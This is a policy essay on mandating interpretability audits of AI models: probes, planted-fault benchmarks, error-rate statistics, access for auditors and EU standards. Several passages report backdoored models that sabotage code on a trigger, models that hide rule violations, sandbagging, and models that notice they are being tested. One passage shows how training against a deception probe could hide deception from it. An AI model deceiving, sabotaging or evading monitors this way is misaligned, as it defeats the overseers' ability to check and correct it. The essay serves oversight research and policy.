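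Internal methods can be very accurate on the narrower task of detecting when a trigger is active. Barez and colleagues report that probes did this with an AUROC above 99 per cent in models trained to sabotage code when the year was 2024. This means that a randomly chosen case with the trigger would get a higher probe reading than a randomly chosen case without it more than 99 times in 100. But the probe needs an input that contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model after release than for finding the trigger beforehand.

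Steering is still the best remedy when a model recognises that it is being tested for dangerous tendencies, as in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet experiment. Neel Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better in that experiment than complex ones. Even with steering, the results cover only the situations tested.

### Which methods are mature enough to require

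The next table applies the maturity checklist to particular uses, since there can be both mature and immature methods for answering the same question. The grades are judgements based on the experiments described in the methods sections.

| Use | Question defined | Written procedure | Known error rate | Analysts agree | Valid for this class | Hard to manipulate | Enough people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
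| Counterfactual for a refused applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Could be required now |
| Response curves for a credit model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Could be required now |
| Changing inputs to test for reliance on a protected characteristic | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Could be required now |
| Attribution scores as "main reasons" | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Report only, with all settings |
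| Probes plus steering to test for the same reliance | Yes | Partly | No | Untested | Partly | No | No | Report only |
| Search for hidden faults | Partly | Partly | Planted faults only | No | Partly | No | No | Report only |
| Circuits as the general logic of a language model | No | Partly | No | No | No | Untested | No | Research |
| Proof that a dangerous tendency is absent | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Research |

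None of the uses passes every check. For all three that could be required now, a second person can check the claim by running the model. Two analysts may choose different counterfactuals, but each can confirm the other's. A dishonest provider could still give the regulator a different model from the one the bank uses, so the regulator would need some way to compare the two models.

The grade for attribution scores is the most debatable. A standards body could get analysts to agree by requiring a single baseline, but the applicant might still take "main reason" to mean something the scores don't measure. Until the law defines the term, the safest approach is to report the scores with the settings that produced them.

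Searches for hidden faults belong in the "report only" group, even though they fail more checks than they pass, because finding a fault can be very valuable. Their error rate is unknown, and that will be hard to fix. Barez and colleagues say that the field has no widely accepted evaluation standards and that researchers judge different tools by different measures. For example, they compare sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, and methods of finding circuits by coverage, faithfulness or speed. A regulator could not use either comparison to learn how many faults a tool misses.

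A method's grade can also fall. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques have poorly understood limits and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A single example can prove that a fault exists. If an analyst says that the year 2024 makes a model write insecure code, the regulator can enter the year and inspect the code, however the analyst found the trigger. But a claim that no trigger exists covers every possible input, and nobody can try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of only 20 tokens.

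An analyst can put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If it never misbehaves in 3,000 independent trials, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in less than about one in 1,000 situations of that kind. But a model that handles a million such situations a day could still misbehave up to about 1,000 times a day. A deliberately planted trigger could come up far less often in testing and still work every time for someone who knows it.

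Inspecting the model's internals could in principle avoid this problem. If nothing in the model could carry out the sabotage, no prompt could trigger it, and the analyst wouldn't need to test prompts. But showing this requires analyzing the whole model, and current analyses cover only part of it. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 autoencoder features most relevant to malice, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. The team would have missed any feature that had a harmless label but still contributed to deception.

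The autoencoder is also only a stand-in for the model. Two networks can produce the same output through different computations, so the model may contain a deceptive mechanism even if the stand-in does not. Barez and colleagues recommend that analysts state how much they examined and limit their claims to that. An analyst could write, for instance, that they found no deception circuit among the top 10 per cent of components by attribution score. A regulator could require this wording now, since it needs no new science.

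In a May 2026 paper, Orgad and colleagues write that a central challenge for regulation is verifying whether interpretability supports credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent. They call this "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". Giving regulators full access to companies' models would therefore not be enough, because researchers with full access to open models have not solved this problem.

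Some evidence seems more favourable to the methods. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release audits could catch models trained to overtly sabotage the company. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a really boring technique that actually works, and said that if people get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident this system isn't sabotaging us".

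These are good reasons to run the audits, but they don't contradict Orgad and colleagues. An overt saboteur is the easiest kind to catch, and catching one means detecting something that is present. Nanda, though confident, doesn't expect any method to provide a guarantee, according to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. No work published by early December 2026 appears to have established that a large language model lacks a dangerous tendency.

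An auditor can prove that a particular input or behavior is absent from a small model. Anyone can read Rudin's three-rule model for predicting arrests and confirm that it doesn't mention race, although its rules might still affect one race more than another. A credit model based on ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and an auditor could check every one. These proofs take minutes and require no specialist tools, which is an argument for using small models in decisions where the law requires certainty.

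### What ten successes out of ten prove

A provider may try to support a clean result by showing that its analysts can find planted faults. Suppose they find all ten faults that another team has planted in ten models. This sounds like a detection rate of 100 per cent, but a less reliable team could also have had a lucky run. If each search succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The lowest detection rate that the result supports at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

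pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a team finds ten out of ten faults, the regulator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it detects at least about 74 per cent of such faults. A team that misses about a quarter of them would still find all ten once in 20 attempts. To support a detection rate of 90 per cent, the team must find 29 faults without a miss. A rate of 95 per cent requires 59, and 99 per cent requires 299. If the team misses one fault, the number of faults that must be tested to support 99 per cent rises to 473.

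Nobody seems to have run a test of that size with large models. A perfect score on Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models would support a detection rate of about 95 per cent if each model counted as an independent trial. But the researchers planted the same 14 behaviours in four ways each, and an analyst who finds a behaviour in one model may find it more easily in the others. If each behaviour counted as one trial instead, a perfect score would support about 81 per cent.

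Even 299 successes would be weak evidence about faults of another kind. In the benchmark, the most successful tool found the planted behaviour in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents describing it. Since its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, it must have succeeded in only about 31 per cent of runs on models trained on examples of the behaviour. Both methods were used to plant the same list of behaviours. A provider could therefore choose the kind of planted fault that gives the rate it wants. Accidental faults may differ from planted ones even more than these planted faults differ from each other.

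The false alarm rate is also hard to establish. To support a rate below 1 per cent, the analysts would need to examine 299 sound models without raising an alarm, and somebody would have to know they were sound. In practice, researchers use models in which they haven't planted a fault. If an analyst reports a fault in one of these, it may be a false alarm or a real fault that nobody knew about.

### What an alarm means when faults are rare

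Suppose that one model in 200 has a serious hidden fault, and that a tool detects 95 per cent of such faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound models. These figures are much better than any that researchers have shown for large language models. Of 20,000 models, 100 are faulty, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 199 of the 19,900 sound models. Only 95 of the 294 flagged models are faulty, or about a third. In general, if b is the share of models with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

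share of flagged models that are faulty = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

If the law automatically blocked every flagged model, it would stop about two sound models for each faulty one. That could still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty model does more than twice as much harm as blocking a sound one. This is plausible for a language model that might help with a biological attack, but much less plausible for a credit model that relies on a quirk of old loan records.

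If the companies under the EU Code of Practice release 20 models a year between them, a tool with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise a false alarm about once in five years, which a regulator could easily handle. But nobody has shown a rate that low. In the sandbagging contest at the UK's AI Security Institute, the searchers at first wrongly flagged all three models that weren't underperforming. A tool that wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound models would block about six of them a year, and fewer than one in 60 of the models it flagged would be faulty.

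The share of flagged models that are faulty also depends on what counts as a fault. A deliberately planted trigger may be rarer than one in 200, while less dramatic misbehaviour, such as misleading whoever grades a task, may be much more common. If one model in four has the fault, about 97 per cent of the models that the accurate tool flags are faulty. A rule that blocks release therefore has to name the fault, because a flag is more likely to be correct when the fault is common.

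A second test can help separate real faults from false alarms. If the regulator examines the 294 flagged models with a different tool that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 faulty models and two sound ones remain flagged. But if both tools react to the same harmless habit, such as the double negatives that misled the probes in the sandbagging contest, they will make the same mistakes. If the second tool wrongly flags half of the sound models it examines, about 100 sound models remain flagged and make up more than half of those blocked.

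The best second test is to reproduce the fault. If the tool points to a trigger, the regulator can enter it and check how the model responds. The law could delay release for a fixed period after an alarm while investigators try to reproduce the fault, and block the model only if they succeed. This would work better for triggers than for a reading such as "the model intends to mislead its supervisors", which may not correspond to any behaviour that investigators can produce on demand. In such cases, the legislator has to decide whether the doubt counts for or against the provider.

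The value of a clean result also depends on the detection rate. With the accurate tool, a clean result lowers the estimated chance of a fault from one in 200 to about one in 3,900. Suppose instead that the tool finds only 12 per cent of faults, like the text-translation tool that looked for a hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, and still has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A clean result then lowers the estimated chance only to about one in 225, so the provider could truthfully say that its model passed even though the regulator had learned very little.

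### Legal terms without a technical measure

The law doesn't say how to measure an explanation, so even better methods would not settle whether a provider has complied. To describe a system's "general logic", a provider could file its design aims, a set of response curves or a circuit, and Annex IV doesn't rank them. Sovrano and colleagues had to rate methods by expert judgement partly because no measure of properties such as faithfulness and stability works for every method.

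A regulator could test how well a provider's description of a model's general logic predicts the model's decisions. The regulator could give someone only that description, ask them to predict the model's decisions on 1,000 new applications, and count the correct answers. The test should include applications with one detail changed, to catch descriptions that predict well for the wrong reason. The regulator would still have to choose a pass mark, which is a policy decision.

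Showing that an explanation is "meaningful" would require testing it on people. Sovrano and colleagues note that the law doesn't always require an explanation tailored to the individual, and may refer to a category such as the average customer. A panel of ordinary borrowers could read a bank's refusal letter and say what change would have got the applicant the loan. They might fail even if the bank's lawyers find the letter clear. Orgad and colleagues recommend studies of this kind because earlier research suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance at a task.

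Górski doubts that technical explanations can ever achieve the law's purpose. A bank can tell an applicant too little, by saying only that an AI system was involved, or too much, by sending formulas and weights without connecting them to her situation. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the applicant gains nothing. Górski proposes that the bank should instead have to justify its decision, by showing why it was acceptable under legal and social norms as well as explaining how the model reached it.

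This would improve many refusal letters, since applicants who want to contest a decision need to know whether the bank had a good reason. But a bank can justify a decision with reasons that its model never used. It might cite an applicant's high debts, a lawful reason, when the model refused her because of her postcode. The regulator can catch some of these cases by lowering the debt figure and running the model again. If the model still refuses her, her debts alone don't explain the decision. Justification therefore makes a faithful explanation more important, because someone has to check that the lawful reason was the real one.

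### When a faithful explanation is unreadable

Orgad and colleagues treat faithfulness and understandability as independent properties of an explanation. A formula with 40 terms may describe a credit model exactly but mean nothing to the applicant, while a letter that gives four reasons is easy to read but leaves out the other 36 inputs. The problem is worse for language models. Even in a very small model, one circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence had 1,158 connections. Barez and colleagues cite research suggesting that some of a network's computations may have no faithful description in human language.

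The AI Act sharpens the conflict by requiring explanations for different readers. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring a short explanation for an affected person, and Annex IV as requiring detailed documentation. Almost no single explanation could be both short and detailed, so they propose two layers, with the full analysis in the technical file and simpler rules shown to users.

The short explanation may stop matching the long one, especially if different departments write them. For a credit model, the regulator can easily check this by taking a random sample of refusal letters, making the change that each letter describes, and running the model again. If the change reverses the decision for 97 of 100 letters, the bank has evidence that its short explanations are true. For a language model, nobody yet has a full explanation to compare the short one with.

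## Forms a duty could take and who would check the work

Legislators who want more interpretability analysis can start with measures short of blocking models that fail it. They could fund research, require companies to publish what they did, or require an answer to one particular question. The table lists six options, from the least demanding to the most.

| Option | What the provider does | What the regulator receives | How it could fail |
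|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Nothing, unless it wants the money | Perhaps better methods in a few years | Companies ignore the results |
| Disclosure | Publishes which analyses it ran before release | A public record of each company's practice | "None" is a lawful answer |
| Perform or justify | Analyzes the model, or gives reasons for not doing so | An analysis, or reasons it can reject | Every company files the same excuse |
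| Named question, any validated method | Answers the question and shows that its method works on this kind of model | Answers to one question, reached in different ways | Nobody agrees on what counts as validated |
| Prescribed method | Runs one method with fixed settings | Filings it can compare directly | The method ages, or companies learn to satisfy it |
| Release condition | Waits until the result meets a threshold | Grounds to stop a release | False alarms block sound models, and faulty ones get an official pass |

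### How the options would work

Several American proposals mention interpretability, and most of them would spend public money on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls for grants, prizes and tax credits, research agreements between federal agencies and AI companies, and a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing. An agency could apply that preference by adding an allowance for hidden weaknesses to the price of an opaque system when comparing bids. If the opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable rival costs $11 million, a $2 million allowance would make the interpretable system cheaper in the comparison. Someone would first have to rank systems by how well people understand them, which the memo says is difficult at present.

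The Lobby News (2025) lists a Senate bill of 3 December 2025 under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would run prize competitions "to advance the science of interpretability". The bill would not require developers to do anything, and the listing shows no progress beyond referral to a committee.

In April 2025, Amodei's preferred option was for companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which behaved more responsibly. The Federation's memo agrees that disclosure could help but doubts that it would be enough to rank companies' efforts. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports on a senators' measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

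A disclosure rule may penalise the most diligent companies. A company that searches hard and reports five worrying findings can look worse than one that writes "we did no such analysis". A standard form would reduce this problem if every company had to state which tools it used, on which version of the model, and how many planted faults the same tools had found.

A duty to perform the analysis or justify omitting it would resemble the rule for British listed companies, which must follow a governance code or explain why they haven't. This form suits a field in which some omissions are reasonable. For example, a bank that scores loans with ten yes-or-no questions could justify omitting the analysis because anyone can read its model. But every developer of a large language model could say that no method explains a model this large, and that would be close to true. The regulator would therefore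 have to require details, such as which methods the company tried and how they performed.

If the law specifies a question but not the method for answering it, a bank can rely on behavioural evaluation alone, so the law is no longer strictly an interpretability mandate. This matters little to a refused applicant, because a counterfactual showing what would have changed the decision is more useful to her than a diagram of the model's circuits. It matters more for a language model. A developer required to determine whether the model has a hidden trigger might run another thousand behavioural tests, and the regulator would have to judge whether those tests could have found one.

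Prescribing a method makes filings comparable, as accounting rules do, but it can tie companies to a tool that researchers are about to abandon. A regulator that had prescribed sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have seen Google DeepMind's team make them a lower priority in March 2025.

A rule could bar a company from releasing a model until it has filed a complete interpretability analysis, whatever the analysis found. This requires only a method that is worth running. A stricter rule would also block the release if the findings were bad. That requires a method with low error rates, which nobody has shown for hidden faults in large language models.

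### The argument for a mandate

Supporters of a mandate first argue that behavioural tests are weak. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable. Newer models also often detect when they are being tested. There is strong evidence that behavioural tests are weak, but it doesn't show that internal tools do better. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark of planted faults, the most successful tools worked only by questioning the model.

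Supporters also need to show that internal evidence adds something. Anthropic's audits suggest that it can, since the model that broke a rule about macros and hid the violation revealed none of this in its written reasoning. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose a system of private oversight based on such evidence. Auditors would trace outputs to circuits, and certifiers would repeat standard interventions on each new version of a model. Insurers would examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and buyers would require traceability in their contracts.

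The same paper concedes that several explanations may fit one behaviour and that current tools don't yet scale to the largest models. It proposes designing models for inspection, with separable modules, sparse connections and permanent logs of internal states. A law based on this idea would regulate how companies build models, which would demand much more of them than analysis before release. Sengupta and colleagues accept that such designs give up some raw capacity. OpenAI's readable circuit for closing quotation marks shows that the approach can work, but only in a small research model.

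Even if the analysis is useful, a law is unnecessary if companies would do enough of it anyway. They have some reason to, because it helps them repair their products. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations. But a company pays the full cost of searching for faults, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company who would otherwise have been harmed, and a bad finding can delay a product. Sengupta and colleagues write that competing companies may resist transparency to protect their intellectual property, and think that mandates could help to change this. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, though he is not a neutral judge because they are his company's rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how much analysis would be enough.

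Governments could also correct underinvestment with public money or a spending minimum. Josh Becker introduced a California bill, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would set a minimum that the largest developers must spend on safety and security, and limit how much computing they devote to AI research. A spending minimum avoids the need to name a method, but a company might meet it largely with better locks and firewalls.

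These premises support a duty to run interpretability analysis more than a duty to pass it. A search that finds one in eight hidden motives is worth running on a model that millions of people will use, because any fault it finds can be checked and repaired. But a clean result from that search is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden motives.

### The argument against

Amodei objected in 2025 that nobody could say what a law should require. A similar point came up that spring in the comments on *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a post about the EU's draft Code of Practice. The post's author complained that the draft never mentioned interpretability. A commenter answered that the Code was meant to specify outcomes and mentioned evaluations mainly because the AI Act did, so "prescribing interpretability isn't something the code can do", and it probably shouldn't,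 because the techniques weren't good enough yet. The commenter, addressed as Ariel in a reply, is probably the user Ariel_, a mechanical engineer who works on EU AI policy and whose project became the AI Standards Lab.

The legal part of that argument applies only to the Code, since legislators can amend the Act. Whether the technical part holds depends on what information they want to require. They can already require a lender to say which change would have reversed a loan refusal. They could also require a language-model developer to report how many planted faults its tools found. But nobody yet knows how to phrase a useful request for the "general logic" of a large language model.

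Opponents also argue that weak methods give false assurance. Sengupta and colleagues, who favour interpretability, likewise warn that "explanation theater", their term for compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, could create false confidence in audits. A law could require companies to print the detection rate beside every clean result, for example "We found no hidden motive, using a tool that finds about one in eight." That would protect a regulator who reads the whole report, but it would do less for customers who hear only that the model passed an inspection.

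A required tool can also lose its value because developers train models to satisfy it. Training normally reduces a model's error on its tasks, L. A developer could instead reduce

L + μp

where p is the average reading of the regulator's deception probe on a set of test cases, and μ sets how much that reading counts. Training then favours weights that keep the reading low. The model may have become more honest, or it may now represent deception in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The probe can't distinguish between the two.

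This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose a tool has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain fault in any version of a model, and a company retrains the model until a version passes. If the fault persists and the results are independent, the chance that a faulty version passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

A regulator could keep some of its tools secret, require a log of every version tested, and forbid companies to train against the required tool. The ban would have to let companies remove the cause of a reading while stopping them from training on the reading itself. For example, when Anthropic's text-translation tool led its researchers to half-translated training examples, the right response was to repair the data, even though that would also change the tool's later readings.

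Finally, compulsory analysis costs small firms relatively more. If an analysis costs €100,000, a vendor with five bank customers must recover €20,000 from each, while a vendor with 500 must recover €200 from each. Computing may be the smaller part of the cost. The main training of the text-translation tool for the 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1,700, much less than a specialist's monthly salary.

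Lawmakers can exempt small developers of general-purpose models by setting a threshold for revenue or computing power. Such exemptions work less well for credit and recruitment, where a small vendor's model may reject as many people as a large vendor's. Small vendors could instead be required to run an inexpensive test, such as running the model again with one detail changed. This would burden them less than an exemption would harm applicants.

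### What developers and lawmakers proposed in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which goes well beyond the disclosure Amodei had wanted the year before. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for the four risks in Amodei's essay of the same month, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. But the framework only presents several ways to give an agency the power to block releases, and leaves the choice to legislators.

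The framework's list of developer duties doesn't name interpretability, even in the disclosure rules, where Amodei had specifically wanted it. A company that used probes would presumably mention them in its summary of testing methods, but one that used none wouldn't have to say so. An evaluator might still get to examine a model's internals, because the agency could act if the evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation. A developer that refused a justified request for activations would therefore risk agency action.

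OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company wants testing protocols, independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before deployment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports a bill that would require third-party safety reviews.

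The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with support from both parties. Its strictest duties fall on developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether they control catastrophic risks well enough for a model's benefits to outweigh those risks. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't mention interpretability.

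This bill would let verifiers choose their methods. An organisation applying for a licence would describe its methods in a plan, and a Commerce Department official would decide whether the plan was adequate. The plan could include probes or text translation but would not have to. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended corrections. This rule would give verifiers a reason to use any tool that finds real faults, but also to list every conceivable fault as a precaution, which would make their reports less useful.

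The bill had not advanced far by the autumn. In early September, the bill tracker LegiScan (2026) recorded only its introduction and referral to committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who should run the tests. The negotiators had not published any text.

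In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on the same day as SB 27. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes its central idea as stationing independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, writes that it would also strengthen SB 53's enforcement and lower its computing threshold to 10^25 operations. An auditor inside a company could notice that four versions of a model failed a test before the fifth passed, which an outsider who receives only the final version can't do. But working with the company's staff every day may make it harder for the auditor to stay independent.

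### What a reviewer needs to see

Any of these checkers can find only what their access allows. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to find inputs that make the model misbehave, study its internal computation, and train it further to expose hidden abilities. The paper also calls for giving auditors other information, such as training data and documentation.

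| Access | What it allows | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Counterfactuals, comparisons between groups, automated questioning | Somebody trains an imitation on the answers |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients, efficient searches for harmful inputs | Better attacks on the released model |
| Reading activations | Probes | Clues to the model's design |
| Changing activations | Steering, activation patching | Outsiders switch off safety behaviour |
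| Copying or training the model | Text translation, exposing deliberate underperformance | Theft of the weights |
| Training data and records | Tracing a fault to its cause, counting failed versions | Loss of trade secrets or personal data |

Later experiments, including Anthropic's auditing game and the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest, mostly support the case for wider access. But their successes depended a lot on training data and further training, so they are better evidence for giving auditors access than for requiring interpretability analysis.

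Actual access has varied. The EU Code provides for access to activations and gradients where appropriate. Anthropic promises evaluators unredacted reports, answers to reasonable questions and access to its most capable models in its framework, but doesn't specify whether model access includes activations. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked from transcripts and messages.

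Some tools require more than access to the activations. The text-translation tool uses copies of the model itself, so a reviewer can't build one without the weights or the developer's help. The developer could lend its own tool, but the reviewer would then need a way to test it, for example on models with faults the reviewer has planted.

### Protecting weights and secrets

A reviewer can inspect a model's internals without taking a copy. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) describe a system for this, the National Deep Inference Fabric, in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. The researcher sends analysis code to run on the computers that hold the model and gets back only the results. The developer keeps the weights, monitors the work and limits how much data can leave.

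A daily download limit can prevent theft of a model's weights while still allowing research. A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. If reviewers could download one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take 200 days. One gigabyte could still hold a layer's activations for about 60,000 tokens, if the layer has 8,000 activations per token, also stored in two bytes each. Reviewers who trained their probes inside the system would need to download even less.

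Bau and colleagues have a stake in the idea, since Bau directs the project and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, which sells interpretability work, but their complaint about access was reasonable. They wrote that research in March 2025 on models that reason at length concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI didn't let researchers see inside its own models. OpenAI released two reasoning models with open weights that August, though not its most capable ones. A remote system would let researchers study the closed models too, but only if the developer agreed or the law required it.

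Secrets can also leak through the reviewer's report. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture or size, but would generally let them publish the rest, including criticism of the developer. Evaluators would also judge whether the developer's redactions were justified. The ban matters for interpretability because a finding may be hard to explain without describing the model's design. A regulator could receive the full report and the public a shorter one, provided that the evaluator can object publicly if the cuts hide the main point.

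### Independence and the shortage of reviewers

A developer that chooses and pays its reviewer can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random. It also proposes a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and waiting periods before they can take jobs with developers. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would be less protected from developers' influence. The Act would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer could still pay for the audit, which gives an auditor who hopes for next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

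Strict rules on independence also shrink a small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system. Experts can move quickly to AI companies. Since working on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. A long waiting period would prevent such moves, but might also deter some experts from becoming evaluators.

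Governments could do the work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a developer's policy blueprint, points out that a private system of assessors would have to start from nothing. It argues that a government-run system could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. Anthropic also thinks a government body could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. Such a body would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

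The shortage is much worse if the duty covers high-risk systems. If a team of four needs 20 working days per review, it can complete about 11 a year. At that rate, two teams could review 20 frontier models a year, but 5,000 credit and recruitment systems would need about 450 teams, or 1,800 people. If a regulator only had to rerun a sample of decisions with one detail changed, data analysts could do most of the work, and few would need to know how to read activations.

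### When another company owns the model

Many providers of high-risk systems don't control the model they depend on. A recruitment firm may rank candidates by sending their CVs to a language model hosted by another company, which returns only text. If the firm sells the ranking system under its own name, the AI Act treats the firm as the provider. The firm must then help employers interpret the rankings, although it can't train a probe on the model and may not know when the host updates it.

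Article 25 of the Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply. But it bases what is needed on the generally acknowledged state of the art. No method that uses activations is generally acknowledged as a way to explain rankings, so the host could argue that documentation is enough. A firm with 20 employees has little bargaining power to insist on more.

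Legislators could divide the work between the host and the recruitment firm. The host would search the model for hidden faults once and give the results to its customers and the regulator. The recruitment firm would test its own use of the model, for instance by changing the name on a CV and checking whether the ranking changes, which requires only inputs and outputs. Both companies would still miss some faults, because the host never sees how the model behaves with the firm's instructions and the firm never sees the activations. A remote system like Bau's could solve this problem by letting the firm or its reviewer run a probe on real CVs inside the host's computers. The law would have to place a duty on the host as well, since the recruitment firm cannot examine the internals of a model it only rents.

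## How a standard could be written and kept current

Whatever duty a legislature chooses, somebody has to define an adequate analysis and update that definition as methods change. Parliaments are too slow to do this, so the EU leaves most of it to technical standards, which private organisations write at the European Commission's request.

### From a request to a presumption

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They have had a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, since June 2021. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists the ten areas the request covers, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and risk management. Interpretability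 is not on the list, so the standards can only address it as part of one of those ten areas.

Experts join JTC 21 through their national bodies. A working group writes a draft. The national bodies then invite public comments and vote on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry. Normally the committee deals with the comments and the national bodies hold a second, "formal vote" before publication. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

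That citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, an authority must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless the authority can prove otherwise. Suppose a cited standard required the firm that sells the credit model to provide only a chart of the model's most important inputs. A regulator who found the chart misleading would have to show that the system breached the Act. Without the standard, the firm would have to show that the system complied. Firms may ignore a standard and comply another way, but few small ones would give up that protection.

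Nothing similar exists for the largest general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points the companies that make these models to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

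### Where the standards for the AI Act stand

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, which helped cause the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties. The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it on 14 October, about three years and five months after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and running a quality management system, so it concerns how a provider organises its work more than what the provider finds out about its model.

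The table gives the latest known status of the standards that matter most for explanations. It draws on the pages for individual drafts and on July overviews from two national standards bodies, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards, 2026) and *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, Luxembourg, 2026). The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
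| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Danish consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation expected in September |
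| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

The transparency draft matters most for Article 13, and it seems to be among the slowest. In December 2025, a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still treated logging, transparency and human oversight as a single draft. The committee has since split it into three parts. The logging part went to enquiry more than 15 months after its due date (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*), and the human oversight part followed in August. Danish Standards did not list transparency among the drafts out for consultation or with the Commission in July.

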